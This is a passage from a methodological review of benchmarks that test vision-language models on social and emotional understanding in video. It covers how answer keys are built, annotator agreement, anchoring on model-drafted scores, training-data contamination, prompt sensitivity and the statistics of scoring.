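Zhou and colleagues do this with a chain of programs. One follows each face and body from frame to frame, and another uses sound and picture to find who is speaking. Others estimate age and gender, separately from the face and from the voice. For questions that ask which person a voice belongs to, the researchers pick clips in which exactly one person's apparent age and gender match the voice. This makes the answer key easy to produce. But the questions never require a model to choose between two women of about the same age, whose voices would be among the hardest to tell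 apart.

Questions have to identify people without revealing extra information. Zadeh and colleagues allowed descriptions such as "the man with a tense voice" but rejected personal names that a viewer couldn't learn from the video. Zhou and colleagues drew a red box around the person in some tasks. Kong and colleagues told the Gemini model that drafted their questions not to write phrases like "the father and son in the video".

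By this standard, the questions about the invented clip are badly written because they refer to the two people as "the employee" and "the manager", which reveals their relationship and much of the answer on power. "The person in the grey jacket" would be better. The transcript can also reveal the relationship if one speaker calls the other "boss". Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second set of transcripts in which placeholders replace family terms and titles.

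### Writing the questions by hand

For each Social-IQ video, two annotators each wrote three questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Two others checked the questions against the guidelines, and disputed questions went back for rewriting. Another two, who hadn't seen the existing answers, then wrote three more right answers and two more wrong ones per question, and two more people checked those answers.

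The guidelines did not allow questions about plain facts, such as "What is the man picking up?", where the answer is a wooden box. "Is the man lifting the box under pressure?" was allowed because it is about the man's state. Why and how questions made up 60 percent of the final set.

Having different annotators write the questions and the answers helps catch questions that don't make sense, and collecting several right answers allows for more than one reading of a scene. But the process is slow, and people who write wrong answers can fall into habits that a model learns to recognise.

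### Writing them with a model and human checkers

Kong and colleagues divided the work between models and 20 paid annotators.

Gemini 2.0 Flash watched each video and wrote eight to ten questions with answers. Some were about what happens in the clip and why, and others were about what would happen next or if something were different. The researchers told it to answer confidently and to avoid words such as "could" and "might". This makes the options clear-cut, but it also removes any uncertainty from questions about someone's feelings before a person has looked at the clip.

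GPT-4o-mini then wrote four distractors for each question. Its prompt included the question and the correct answer but nothing from the video, so it could not check that the distractors were false. If the question is how the employee feels and the answer is "disappointed", it might well offer "resigned" as a distractor, although both fit. Human checkers have to catch such cases.

Next, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4o-mini each answered all of the roughly 27,000 questions. Kong and colleagues threw out every question that all three got right as too easy. At least two annotators then independently answered each remaining question. Kong and colleagues kept only the 3,096 questions on which the annotators all gave the same answer, about one in nine of the drafts. The annotators also wrote 2,359 new questions, for which GPT-4o-mini again supplied the distractors. Finally, a program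 evened out the style and length of the options so that a model couldn't pick the right answer because it was the longest.

The benchmark has 5,455 questions. The first version, from June 2025, was much larger. The paper's abstract gives 8,792 questions, but the text elsewhere gives 8,728, and only the second figure matches the sum of the benchmark's parts.

| Group of questions | First version (2025) | Final version (2026) |
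|---|---|---|
| The three models agreed on the answer | 3,273 | 0 |
| The models disagreed and people settled the answer | 3,096 | 3,096 |
| People wrote the question | 2,359 | 2,359 |
| Total | 8,728 | 5,455 |

The whole difference therefore comes from the group of questions on which the models agreed. In the first version, Kong and colleagues kept some of this group. They dropped questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the video, had the same model rate the rest for difficulty, and took the one or two hardest per clip, which they checked themselves. In the final version they left out the whole group to focus on harder questions. The same model should score lower on the smaller final set, so comparing published scores requires knowing which version produced them.

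Removing questions that models answer correctly also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose four models each answer 70 percent of the draft questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, and the builders remove every question that the first three all answer correctly. That removes about 34 percent of the drafts. On the rest, each of those three models scores about 54 percent, while the fourth, which is equally good, still scores 70 percent. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gap would be smaller. Gemini 2.0 Flash was part of the SIV-Bench filter and is also one of the models the benchmark scores. It also wrote the first draft of many answers, which could raise its score, and the net effect is unknown.

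### Building distractors from models' mistakes

Zhou and colleagues automate more of the work in *HumanVBench*, which has 2,475 questions in 16 tasks. Where the answer is a number or a fixed category, templates turn the output of the annotation programs into questions. Six tasks, including three about emotion, need written descriptions and go through a longer process.

For a question about what a person's face shows, software crops the video to that face and a vision-language model describes the result. The builders adjust the selection so that, for instance, positive and negative emotions are about equally common, which avoids the lopsided mix of PIVOTS-Bench. GPT-4 then turns the description into a question. Several vision-language models, including Gemini, VideoLLaMA3 and ShareGPT4Video, answer it and vote on the answers. The winning answer becomes the provisional key and the others become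 distractors. GPT-4 alters any distractor that is too close to the key.

Finally, a person sees the options in shuffled order, so they can't tell which one the models preferred. They pick the correct option, or write a new answer if none is correct. On average, 72 percent of the questions already contained a correct option, ranging from 81 percent for recognising an emotion to 63 percent for comparing how strongly different people feel.

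Zhou and colleagues estimate that one person can produce about three times as many questions this way as by writing them from scratch. Their formula divides 1 by the share of questions that need a new answer, as though confirming an existing answer took no time. The checker still has to watch the clip and read the options, so the real saving is probably smaller.

Wrong answers that a model gave should be more tempting than ones invented without the clip. To check this, the researchers counted how often 25 open models chose each distractor, and found that about 90 percent of the distractors were chosen by at least one model. That is a low bar, because 25 models guessing at random among four options would leave fewer than one distractor in a thousand unchosen. The method also puts the contributing models at a disadvantage, because the options include their own earlier mistakes. VideoLLaMA3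 and ShareGPT4Video both contributed answers and were later tested.

### Measuring agreement on the key

Builders usually defend a key by showing that raters agree. Cohen's kappa corrects the share of identical answers for chance with the formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer.

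Suppose two raters judge whether power is equal or unequal in 100 pairs of people, and each says "equal" 70 times. By chance they would both say "equal" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of cases and both say "unequal" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, so chance agreement (*p*ₑ) is 0.58. If they agree on 86 pairs, kappa is (0.86 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.67. If they had used all five points of a scale equally often, chance agreement would be only 0.20, and the same 86 percent would give a kappa of 0.83.

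Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement in the data and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned at random. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The ordinal form, which Zhang and colleagues used, also accounts for distance, so +1 against +2 counts as a small disagreement and −2 against +2 as a large one. Basic Cohen's kappa counts both as equal mismatches. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.80 as the threshold for reliable data, and the overall alpha for PIVOTS-Bench is just above it at 0.81.

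Agreement scores depend on the stage at which the builders measure them. On SIV-Bench, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.52 among the three models on all the drafts and 0.68 among people on the questions that the models disputed. Kong and colleagues take 0.68 as evidence that people can settle the hard cases, but people still disagreed about a fair number of them, which the unanimity rule then removed. With only two raters, the rule can let a bad question through, because two people guessing at random among five options will agree one time in five. Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for two annotators, but they measured it on 240 questions that had already passed human checking, which should be easier to agree on.

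### When the model drafts the key

High agreement is harder to interpret when the raters start from a model's answers, as they did for PIVOTS-Bench. For the Social-IQ clips, GPT-5 first scored every scale and direction, using the existing questions and answers about each video, some basic information and the definitions of the six scales. Members of the research team were then asked to check that each score fitted the definitions, with special attention to scores of −2 and +2, but they didn't need to score again. They changed 25.3 percent of the scores. GPT-5 was later one of the models tested against the reviewed scores.

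The danger is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number they have already seen. GPT-5 might give the employee in the invented clip 0 for power. A reviewer who sees two people politely taking turns, which the guide lists as a sign of 0, might then accept the score. Without the draft, the same reviewer might have noticed who needed permission and given −1. If three reviewers all keep the 0, they agree perfectly and alpha goes up, although the score is wrong. Checking extreme scores most closely wouldn't catch this mistake, because 0 is in the middle of the scale.

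Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's drafts had distorted reviewers' scores. On 35 of the 191 videos, they compared fully human scores with scores that people had made by correcting GPT-5, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. This is evidence against a gross distortion, because the two sets of scores would have differed more if the drafts had pulled reviewers far from their own opinions.

But it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If the 35 videos have the same mix of scores as the whole benchmark, a kappa of 0.84 means that about 88 percent of the scores were identical. Kappa doesn't show whether the other 12 percent were ordinary differences of opinion, scattered in all directions, or nearly all cases where the corrected score stayed the same as GPT-5's draft. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 9 points on the Social-IQ clips and 4 on the YouTube videos, so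 a bias of this size could account for much of its lead.

There is also no figure for how closely two fully human sets of scores would agree. They might also agree at 0.84, in which case the drafts did no visible harm, or at 0.95, which would mean the drafts changed the scores. All the raters belonged to the team that developed the scales, so they may share assumptions that neither method would expose.

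GPT-5's scores suggest that it didn't simply repeat its draft answers in the test. About 75 percent of the drafts survived review, so repeating them would have scored about 75 percent. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on the Social-IQ clips and 59 percent on the YouTube videos. In the test it saw eight frames and a transcript instead of the written questions and answers, and it evidently judged many scenes differently. It may still have gained points where it made the same mistake in both the draft and the test.

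Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out anchoring and advise caution about comparisons that involve GPT-5. Other models' scores could be affected too, although they say otherwise because those models took no part in the scoring. If the key contains GPT-5's errors, another model loses a point each time it gives the right answer where the key is wrong.

A clean check would randomly assign raters from outside the project either to score clips from scratch or to correct drafts. Two people in the first group would score each clip, to show how well independent raters agree. The builders would then count how often the corrected scores differ from the independent ones in the direction of the draft. They could also change some drafts by one point before anyone sees them and count how many of these errors the raters leave uncorrected. The simplest way to protect the scoreboard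 is to draft the key with a model that won't be tested, or to score GPT-5 only on the clips that people rated without its help.

### Videos that models may have seen in training

Developers train vision-language models on huge amounts of online material, which may include a benchmark's videos. Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out for PIVOTS-Bench. They noticed that models did better on their YouTube videos than on the Social-IQ clips. One possible reason they give is that models may have seen more of YouTube in training than of the licensed film clips in Social-IQ 2.0. This contrast is doubtful because films are only one of the three sources of Social-IQ 2.0, and the MultiComp Lab's download script also fetches the benchmark's videos from YouTube.

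They also argue that a model that has seen a clip may understand the scene better but can't have memorised its ratings, because nobody had published the six scores before. This is a good point, but it is weaker for the Social-IQ clips. GPT-5 drafted those scores from questions and answers that people had already written, and the lab has offered the answers to its training and validation questions for download since 2023. A model trained on that file would have seen some of the evidence used to draft the scores.

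Zhang and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that familiarity explains the gap. The gap varies from under two points for GPT-5 to over seven for a small Qwen model, but companies train on different data, so familiarity would produce uneven gaps too. The better evidence is that prompt changes that raised scores on the Social-IQ clips lowered them on the YouTube videos, which familiarity wouldn't predict. This suggests that the two groups differ in kind, though it doesn't rule out some effect of familiarity.

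Tests that reuse published answers run a greater risk that a model has already seen them. The answers to the multiple-choice questions that Mathur and colleagues took from Social-IQ 2.0 are public. The lab withheld the answers to its test questions, which is safer. Zhou and colleagues discarded the existing captions and descriptions of their footage and generated all the annotations themselves. This keeps old labels out of the test, but a model may still have seen the videos. SIV-Bench is vulnerable in its questions about what will happen next, because a model might remember the answer if the clip comes from a film.

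The most convincing control would be footage recorded after the tested models' training data ends, with answers that the builders keep private. Zhang and colleagues say they couldn't assemble such a set for the current version, and it would need new clips every time a newer model came out. An easier test is to ask a model what happens in the minute after a clip stops. If it describes events it couldn't have guessed, its training data probably included the video or an account of it. If it can't describe them, the result is less informative, because training on a video may help a model even if it can't recall the plot.

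## How the prompt shapes the answer

Once the clips and the answer key are ready, a tester has to write the prompt, the instructions that reach the model along with each clip. Mathur and colleagues use a long one for holistic social analysis. Besides the sampled pictures and the transcript, the model gets a list of what to describe under four headings:

- Scene description: the setting, the time of day and the mood.
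- Individuals: each person's appearance, facial expressions and actions.
- Topic and context: the main topic, the background, and how the people are related.
- Socio-emotional analysis: the emotional dynamics, the power dynamics, and any conflict or harmony.

Fixed headings in the prompt make descriptions easier to compare. If the only instruction is to describe the clip and the model doesn't mention power, a grader can't tell whether it missed the difference in power or left it out as too obvious. People leave it out too, as Hoppler and colleagues' diarists usually did. But headings also reveal what the graders are looking for and make it easy to write an answer that looks complete.

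### A free answer and a structured one

The two answers below are invented, like the clip of the employee and the manager. The first responds to the bare instruction "Describe what happens in this clip":

*Two people are talking in an office. One asks for Friday off. The other smiles and says no, and the first person says that's fine.*

The second responds to the fourth heading of Mathur and colleagues' prompt:

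*Emotional dynamics: The employee starts out hopeful and seems disappointed by the refusal, but stays composed. The manager is friendly but firm.*

*Power dynamics: The manager decides on the employee's time off, and the employee accepts the decision.*

*Conflict or harmony: There is mild tension over the request, but both people stay polite and the conversation ends in harmony.*

A model could have written nearly all of the structured answer from the transcript, though the answer seems much more perceptive. Most people are hopeful when they ask for a day off and disappointed when they don't get it. The answer doesn't mention the lowered eyes, the best evidence in the clip that the employee minds. Its last line is also hard to mark wrong because it reports some conflict and some harmony.

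Real answers contain similar padding. When Mathur and colleagues asked MiniCPM-V2.6, a small open model, about the nodding man, it filled in every heading and added that people commonly nod to show engagement, a general fact about nodding that it could have written without the video.

A prompt can also lead a model to give an answer when there is nothing to report. Mathur and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for "any evident" power dynamics and for conflict or harmony "if there are any". The line on emotional dynamics has no such condition, so a model is expected to describe them even for two strangers waiting for a lift. A model that leaves out a heading may also lose marks, because the graders reward detail and following the prompt.

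Asking about hidden feelings may lead a model to report them even when it is allowed to answer "none". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, told models what a person in a clip felt and asked whether the person was hiding, exaggerating or otherwise changing how that feeling showed. On clips where "none" was the correct answer, the systems they analysed still reported some such change 76 to 96 percent of the time, most often that the person was suppressing the feeling. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question from poor reading of faces and voices, but error rates this high suggest that the question plays a part.

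### Five prompts for one model

The best controlled evidence on prompts comes from PIVOTS-Bench. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the same clips with five different prompts. Each prompt came with eight pictures, the transcript and the definitions of all six scales. Three of the prompts differ mainly in how many scores the model gives at once:

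- Separate: one score, for one scale in one direction.
- Joint: six scores, for all the scales in one direction.
- Pairwise: twelve scores, for all the scales in both directions.

The other two prompts ask for one score at a time but add advice on how to reach it. The multi-stage prompt tells the model to act as a research psychologist with 30 years' experience and to find a quote or behaviour that supports each score. It warns against choosing 0 to be safe. The model should then score valence and involvement, go on to the other four scales, score everything afresh, and settle any differences between the two rounds.

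The cue-based prompt lists ten kinds of detail to look for, such as posture, gaze and clothing, which closely match the categories the human annotators used to record their reasons. The prompt also includes a worked example in which a senior colleague gives a junior one unwanted career advice. The senior finds the talk pleasant (+1), while the junior smiles tightly and finds it unpleasant (−1). The invented clip has the same two scores, so a model could get them right just by copying the example.

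The table shows the percentage of exactly correct scores. The "other five" columns leave out power and are simple averages of the published figures.

| Prompt | Social-IQ clips: all six scales | Power | Other five | YouTube videos: all six scales | Power | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 34.5 | 62.6 | 28.6 | 40.8 | 67.9 | 35.2 |
| Joint | 43.3 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 82.2 | 29.9 |
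| Pairwise | 42.2 | 63.6 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 87.0 | 30.2 |
| Multi-stage | 41.2 | 60.1 | 37.5 | 31.5 | 38.0 | 30.2 |
| Cue-based | 40.5 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 32.4 | 60.8 | 26.8 |

Every alternative beat separate scoring by 6 to 9 points on the Social-IQ clips, but none did on the YouTube videos, where the two prompts with added advice lowered the average by 8 or 9 points.

Zhang and colleagues think this is because the two groups of clips show different kinds of interaction. The Social-IQ clips mostly show everyday scenes with clear signals. The researchers argue that scoring the scales together on these clips lets the model use evidence about one scale to judge another, much as people form an overall impression. The YouTube conversations are more restrained, and an overall impression may make it harder to judge a single scale. Fixed steps and lists of cues may also confuse the model when there are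 few obvious cues to find. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes.

### Other explanations for the pattern

One possibility is that the prompts changed which scores the model tended to give, and that some scores are correct much more often than others. On power, 544 of the 765 correct answers are 0, so a model that always answered 0 would get 71 percent. At most 170 of those 0s come from the YouTube clips, so at least 374 of the 595 Social-IQ answers are 0. Always answering 0 would score at least 63 percent on the Social-IQ clips, about as much as Qwen scored with its best prompt. Differences of a few points in that column are therefore weak evidence of how well the model judges power.

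On the YouTube videos, changing only the prompt moved the power score from 38.0 to 87.0 percent. The multi-stage prompt, which warns against answering 0, produced the lowest score. That warning is reasonable for a model that answers 0 too often, but it could lower scores a lot where 0 is usually correct. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same warning lowered the score by only 2.5 points on the Social-IQ clips. It may matter more when the signs of power are faint and a model that has to avoid 0 must pick a side. Many of the YouTube videos are interviews, and the rating guide lists setting the agenda as a sign of holding more power. A model might therefore give the interviewer +1 when the raters saw two equals.

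The reversal between the two groups of clips remains when the Power scale is excluded. The four alternatives still beat separate scoring by 8 to 11 points on the Social-IQ clips and trail it by 5 to 8 points on the YouTube videos. Including Power makes the YouTube loss from joint and pairwise scoring look smaller, and it makes the multi-stage prompt look worse than joint and pairwise scoring. On the other five YouTube scales, these three prompts are within half a point of each other.

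Correct answers are unevenly distributed on the scales other than power too. Joint scoring raised scores most on stance (from 31.5 to 54.2 percent), involvement and valence, and hardly at all on power or objective. On stance, involvement and valence, +1 is the most common correct answer, at 56, 45 and 55 percent respectively. A prompt that made the model answer +1 more often would raise its scores on all three. Zhang and colleagues describe the Social-IQ clips as mostly positive and the YouTube videos as mostly serious, so such a prompt would probably help less on the YouTube videos.

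The valence figures don't quite fit this account, because joint scoring also raised valence accuracy on the YouTube videos, from 34.9 to 44.9 percent. The published counts of correct answers combine both groups of clips, so they can't show whether it holds. A tester with the raw answers could count how often the model gave each score under each prompt. Averaging accuracy across the five possible scores would also help, because a rare −2 would then count as much as a common +1. A check like this is necessary because always giving the most common correct answer on each scale would score 50 percent overall, more than any average in the table.

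The answer key could also favour joint scoring, because GPT-5 drafted all six scores for a character together. If it tended to rate pleasant conversations as cooperative too, and reviewers did not correct this, a model that also scores the scales together would match the key more often.

The YouTube percentages may also not cover every question. That group has 170 questions per scale, but the percentages in the table fit only about 92 to 108 answers. All the pairwise figures, for instance, fit 92 answers, and the 87.0 percent for power is 80 out of 92. Some answers may have been missing or unreadable. If the pairwise prompt failed on 15 questions that the joint prompt answered, counting those as wrong would cut the pairwise prompt's power score to about 75 percent and its overall average to about 34 percent.

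With so few answers, the gaps of 1 and 2 points between separate scoring and the joint and pairwise prompts on the YouTube videos could easily be due to chance. Even the 5-point loss on the other five scales could be, but the 8-point loss with the cue-based prompt is harder to attribute to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the model three times on the YouTube videos and found very little variation. The variance they report for power corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point. So the model answers consistently when nothing changes, but repeating one prompt would not reveal the 49-point range in the power column.

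### Instructions a model can't follow

The multi-stage prompt may have failed partly because of how it is written. It tells the model to treat the first case as a standard and compare later cases with it, but the template contains only one question. If each question went to the model separately, there were no earlier cases to compare. The "blind review" is also not blind if the model writes down its first scores, because it can't ignore them when it scores again. The prompt ends by telling the model to output its score directly, and a model that follows this instruction may skip the four phases.

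Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that step-by-step procedures work better when a program carries out the steps. They gave GPT-5 a written record of the events in each clip, with notes on what those events mean to the people in it. Adding a description of the order in which to draw conclusions raised the model's average score by less than 1 point out of 100. When the model also had to produce the conclusions one at a time, citing evidence for each, the average rose by more than 5 points. The two gains were measured at different settings for how long the model could reason, but each comparison held that setting fixed.

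### Prompts about what people think and feel

In principle, a prompt could help a model by reminding it that people have beliefs, wishes and feelings that don't always show. Theory of mind is the ability to work these out. *R³-VQA* (2025), from Peking University and several other institutions, built a test from 316 YouTube clips and added a theory-of-mind prompt to some runs. The prompt encouraged models to analyse the characters' mental states and the events around them, and to link these into a chain of causes before answering.

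On the 4,840 questions that a model wrote and experts checked, overall accuracy was lower with subtitles and the prompt than with subtitles alone in 10 of 17 comparisons. Six of the seven gains were smaller than 1 point. The team still concludes that the prompt improved performance for all but one model.

The seventh gain, nearly 10 points for GPT-4o mini, is doubtful. The model scored almost the same with subtitles (64.63 percent) as without them (64.59 percent), though subtitles helped most of the other models. The subtitles may not have reached it in that run. If they did reach it in the run with the theory-of-mind prompt, they would explain much of the gain. Its accuracy on plain questions about events rose from 62 to 82 percent, and a reminder about mental states shouldn't help much with those.

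The exception was mPLUG-Owl3, an open model, whose accuracy fell from 69 to 37 percent. The team accepted only answers that exactly matched the required format, so a model that responded to such a prompt by writing out its reasoning could lose the point even when it picked the right option. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

The prompt seems to work better on 316 harder questions that people wrote to make Gemini 1.5 Pro fail. GPT-4o's score rose from 48.7 to 53.8 percent, or 16 more correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained almost 5 points when it received video but lost 1 point when it received sampled frames. Across the eight comparisons on these questions, four scores rose and four fell.

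Li and colleagues tried a more specific prompt, based on the psychological theory of appraisal. According to this theory, an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, and not only on the event itself. Their prompt covers four judgements, which for the employee in the invented clip would be:

- Relevance: does getting Friday off matter to the employee?
- Implication: what does the refusal change?
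- Coping potential: could the employee object, or swap shifts with someone?
- Normative significance: would it be improper to argue with the manager?

Someone who thinks these through may see why a disappointed person would say "That's fine". But the clip shows nothing about the employee's plans for Friday, so a model may have to guess.

In a test of five tasks with 150 questions each, the appraisal prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 58.9 to 60.6 out of 100. The largest gain was on explaining what caused an emotion, from 75.4 to 80.0. The score for recognising the emotion and its visible signs fell from 56.8 to 55.6. The same prompt might therefore raise or lower a model's score depending on which skill is tested.

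Li and colleagues also tested the prompt on moments when a person's feelings differ from what they show, as the employee's do. When simply asked to describe the clip, GPT-5 identified the felt emotion in 50 percent of 58 such moments. The appraisal prompt barely changed this, but giving the model the results of a separate appraisal raised it to 60 percent, about six more moments. Qwen3-VL identified the felt emotion in 40 percent of 55 moments with the ordinary request, 47 percent with the appraisal prompt and 51 percent with the separate appraisal.

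With the separate appraisal, Qwen3-VL mistook the displayed emotion for the real one in only 2 percent of cases, but it gave another wrong emotion, or none, in 47 percent. Although the notes helped it detect that the smile was misleading, it often failed to identify the emotion behind it. Because all these moments involved a mismatch, the comparison doesn't measure how often the notes lead a model to infer a hidden feeling that isn't there. That is a real risk, since Li and colleagues' full system, which uses appraisals throughout, was better than GPT-5 alone at spotting suppressed emotions but worse at recognising when people showed what they felt.

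### Wording, personas and the order of answers

Smaller changes to a prompt can matter too. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o and six open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families on the emotions that still images evoke in viewers. Still images are easier to control than video, but the results may not carry over fully to clips of people talking.

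With the ordinary prompt, the model chose from an alphabetical list of emotions. When Bhattacharyya and Wang put the negative emotions first, the open models did worse on average, while GPT-4o was unaffected. Putting the positive emotions first helped the LLaVA models slightly. Removing the list had a larger effect. Every family of models did much worse, even though the scoring was more lenient because a program matched each free answer to the label closest in meaning instead of requiring the exact word. With the list, models were more likely to mistake a negative emotion for a positive one than the reverse, but without it, all except GPT-4o were more likely to make the opposite mistake.

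Telling models to take on an optimistic or pessimistic personality lowered all of their scores. Models told to be pessimistic gave nearly every image a negative label, most often sadness. A company might well give its assistant a cheerful personality, so a published score for the model without that personality may not apply to the assistant. Asking models to reason before answering had mixed effects. Considering the foreground and background of an image separately helped GPT-4o but not the other models. The LLaVA models gained most from writing a caption first.

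These experiments changed the order of emotion words, which isn't quite the same as moving the correct answer from B to D. A tester can measure the effect of answer position directly by asking each question several times with the correct option under different letters. For the invented clip, a model that picks "Disappointed, but unwilling to show it" only when it is the second option isn't reliably identifying the employee's feelings.

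Solved examples in prompts also need scrutiny. Mathur and colleagues' multiple-choice prompt includes one, in which the answer is D and a woman is annoyed. They ran each model three times with the transcript and three times without it, at a temperature of zero or close to it. Temperature controls only how much a model's answers vary at random, so these runs can't show whether a different example would change the score.

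Even a sample of the answer format might influence a model's answers. The sample in Zhang and colleagues' separate prompt is −2, the rarest correct score on four of the six scales. Both samples in the joint prompt give +1 for stance, the scale on which joint scoring improved accuracy most, and +1 is the most common correct score on that scale. Copying the samples doesn't fully explain the results, because they also give +2 for objective, the most common correct score on that scale, and accuracy on objective didn't improve. But replacing the sample numbers with placeholders is an easy way to avoid any such influence.

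### Choosing a prompt and reporting its effect

A tester should choose the prompt on clips that won't count towards the score. Trying five prompts on the test clips and reporting the best score overstates what the model can do, because some of the best prompt's lead is luck. The practice clips should come from different videos but show the same kinds of interaction as the test clips. A tester who chose a prompt for Qwen3-VL-32B on the Social-IQ clips would have picked joint scoring, which got 38.6 percent on the YouTube videos, compared with 40.8 percent for separate scoring.

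Every model should get the same chance to benefit from a change of prompt. With separate scoring, Qwen3-VL-32B was about 13 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Social-IQ clips. Giving only Qwen the joint prompt would shrink the gap to 4.5 points, but it would leave unknown how much Gemini might have gained from the same prompt.

After choosing the main prompt, the tester should write several others before seeing any test results and run them all. They should differ in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the clip, such as the wording, the order of the options and the sample answer. Comparing a free prompt with a structured one is also useful, but the two measure somewhat different abilities, so their scores should go in separate columns. Some test clips should show no power dynamics or conflict, so the tester can count how often each prompt leads the model to invent them.

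The report should include the exact text of every prompt, the number of usable answers each one produced, and the range and median of the scores. It should give a separate figure for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of clips. Li and colleagues estimate this by drawing videos at random from their test 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. They keep all the questions about a video together, since a model that misinterprets a clip will probably get several of them wrong. Their own system beat GPT-5 by 5.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.4 to 7.2. That interval shows how the lead might change with other videos, but not with another prompt for GPT-5.

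Across the five prompts in PIVOTS-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B has a median score of 41.2 percent on the Social-IQ clips (range 34.5 to 43.3) and 38.6 percent on the YouTube videos (range 31.5 to 40.8). Its scores for power on the YouTube videos vary more, from 38.0 to 87.0, with a median of 67.9. With the separate prompt, all five models that Zhang and colleagues compared scored between 66.7 and 73.7 for power on those videos, so the choice of prompt could have put Qwen3-VL-32B first or last.

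## Scoring answers chosen from a list or scale

When a model answers with a letter or a number, a program can mark the answer. The usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right option on 82 percent of the 943 four-option questions that Mathur and colleagues took from Social-IQ 2.0. To judge whether that is good, a reader needs to know how well people do and how well a model could do without understanding the clips.

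### What to compare accuracy with

Chance level is the score expected from guessing at random, which is 25 percent with four options and one right answer. It differs a lot between tests. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *E³mo-Bench*, tested 16 models on questions about emotion in video. They mixed yes-no questions with questions that have more options, so guessing earns about 40 percent. The best model scored 60 percent on clips chosen for the feelings they cause in viewers. A simple formula puts such scores on a common scale:

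(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

By this measure, Gemini's 82 percent is 76 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the 60 percent is 33 percent of the way.

Qwen-Audio, a model that takes sound but no pictures, scored 30 percent, far below chance, on yes-no questions comparing the emotions expressed in two clips. Gao and colleagues balanced the answers, so a model that always said yes would get about 50 percent. Many of Qwen-Audio's replies probably contained no usable answer and counted as wrong, which is a different problem from misjudging emotions.

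The most-common-answer baseline is the score for giving the most common answer every time. It is about the same as chance when builders shuffle the options of multiple-choice questions. On a rating scale it can be much higher, because one rating may be very common, as 0 is on the PIVOTS-Bench power scale. On the Social-IQ clips, the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 51 percent for power. That is two and a half times the 20 percent expected from guessing, but at least 11 points below the score for always answering 0.

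Across all six scales, with the two groups of clips combined, GPT-5 scored about 57 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 49 percent. Always choosing the most common answer, without using the video, would score 50 percent, so Gemini did no better than that baseline.

The human baseline is the score people get on the same questions. Mathur and colleagues put it at about 85 percent for ordinary viewers, which makes Gemini's 82 percent look much stronger. People may miss the other 15 percent because they weren't paying attention or because the questions have more than one reasonable answer. A model that scored 97 percent would agree with the answer key more often than people do, and a tester should then check whether it had seen the answers in training.

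A human baseline can also show that a model's low score isn't caused by a flawed test. On the questions in *R³-VQA* that people wrote to make Gemini 1.5 Pro answer incorrectly, the best model scored 54 percent and people scored 80 percent. The comparison is fairest when people and models get the same evidence, because people who hear a clip have an advantage over a model that gets only pictures and a transcript.

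### How much of a lead is luck

The 943 questions are a sample of all the questions someone could ask about social scenes, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* separate questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.821 × 0.179 / 943) = 0.024

or 2.4 points either way. Gemini's score is therefore roughly 80 to 85 percent.

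The true margin is probably wider because the questions come from only 145 clips, about 6.5 per clip, and mistakes on the same clip tend to occur together. Multiplying the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) corrects for this, where *m* is the number of questions per clip and ρ is the correlation between results on the same clip. The margin grows to 3.0 points if ρ is 0.1 and to 3.5 points if ρ is 0.2.

GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent, with 33 fewer correct answers than Gemini. Since both models answered the same questions, the right comparison is a paired test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

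Suppose only one of the two models was right on each of 201 questions, Gemini on 117 and GPT-4o on 84. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and a gap of 33 or more would turn up about 2 percent of the time. With 301 such questions, split 167 to 134, it would turn up about 6 percent of the time. A given lead is therefore weaker evidence when there are more questions that only one model gets right.

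Testing many pairs of models can also produce significant differences by luck. Mathur and colleagues' main results cover 13 systems, which make 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, about four pairs would still pass a 5 percent significance threshold. They used the Holm correction to guard against this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Once a product passes 0.05, that result and all later ones don't count as significant. For example, a p-value of 0.02 multiplied by ten becomes 0.20, which isn't significant.

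Gemini's 3.5-point lead over GPT-4o isn't statistically significant (p = 0.19 after correction), though Gemini did significantly beat every other model in that comparison. The lead could still be real, and 145 clips may be too few to confirm it.

### Partial credit for choosing two cues

Some questions in PIVOTS-Bench show a picture from a clip and five visual cues, such as a posture or a facial expression. The model has to pick the two that best support a rating. It earns 1 point if both are correct and half a point if only one is.

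There are ten ways to pick two cues from five. One of them has both right cues, six have one and three have none. A model that guesses therefore expects

(1/10 × 1) + (6/10 × 0.5) + (3/10 × 0) = 0.4

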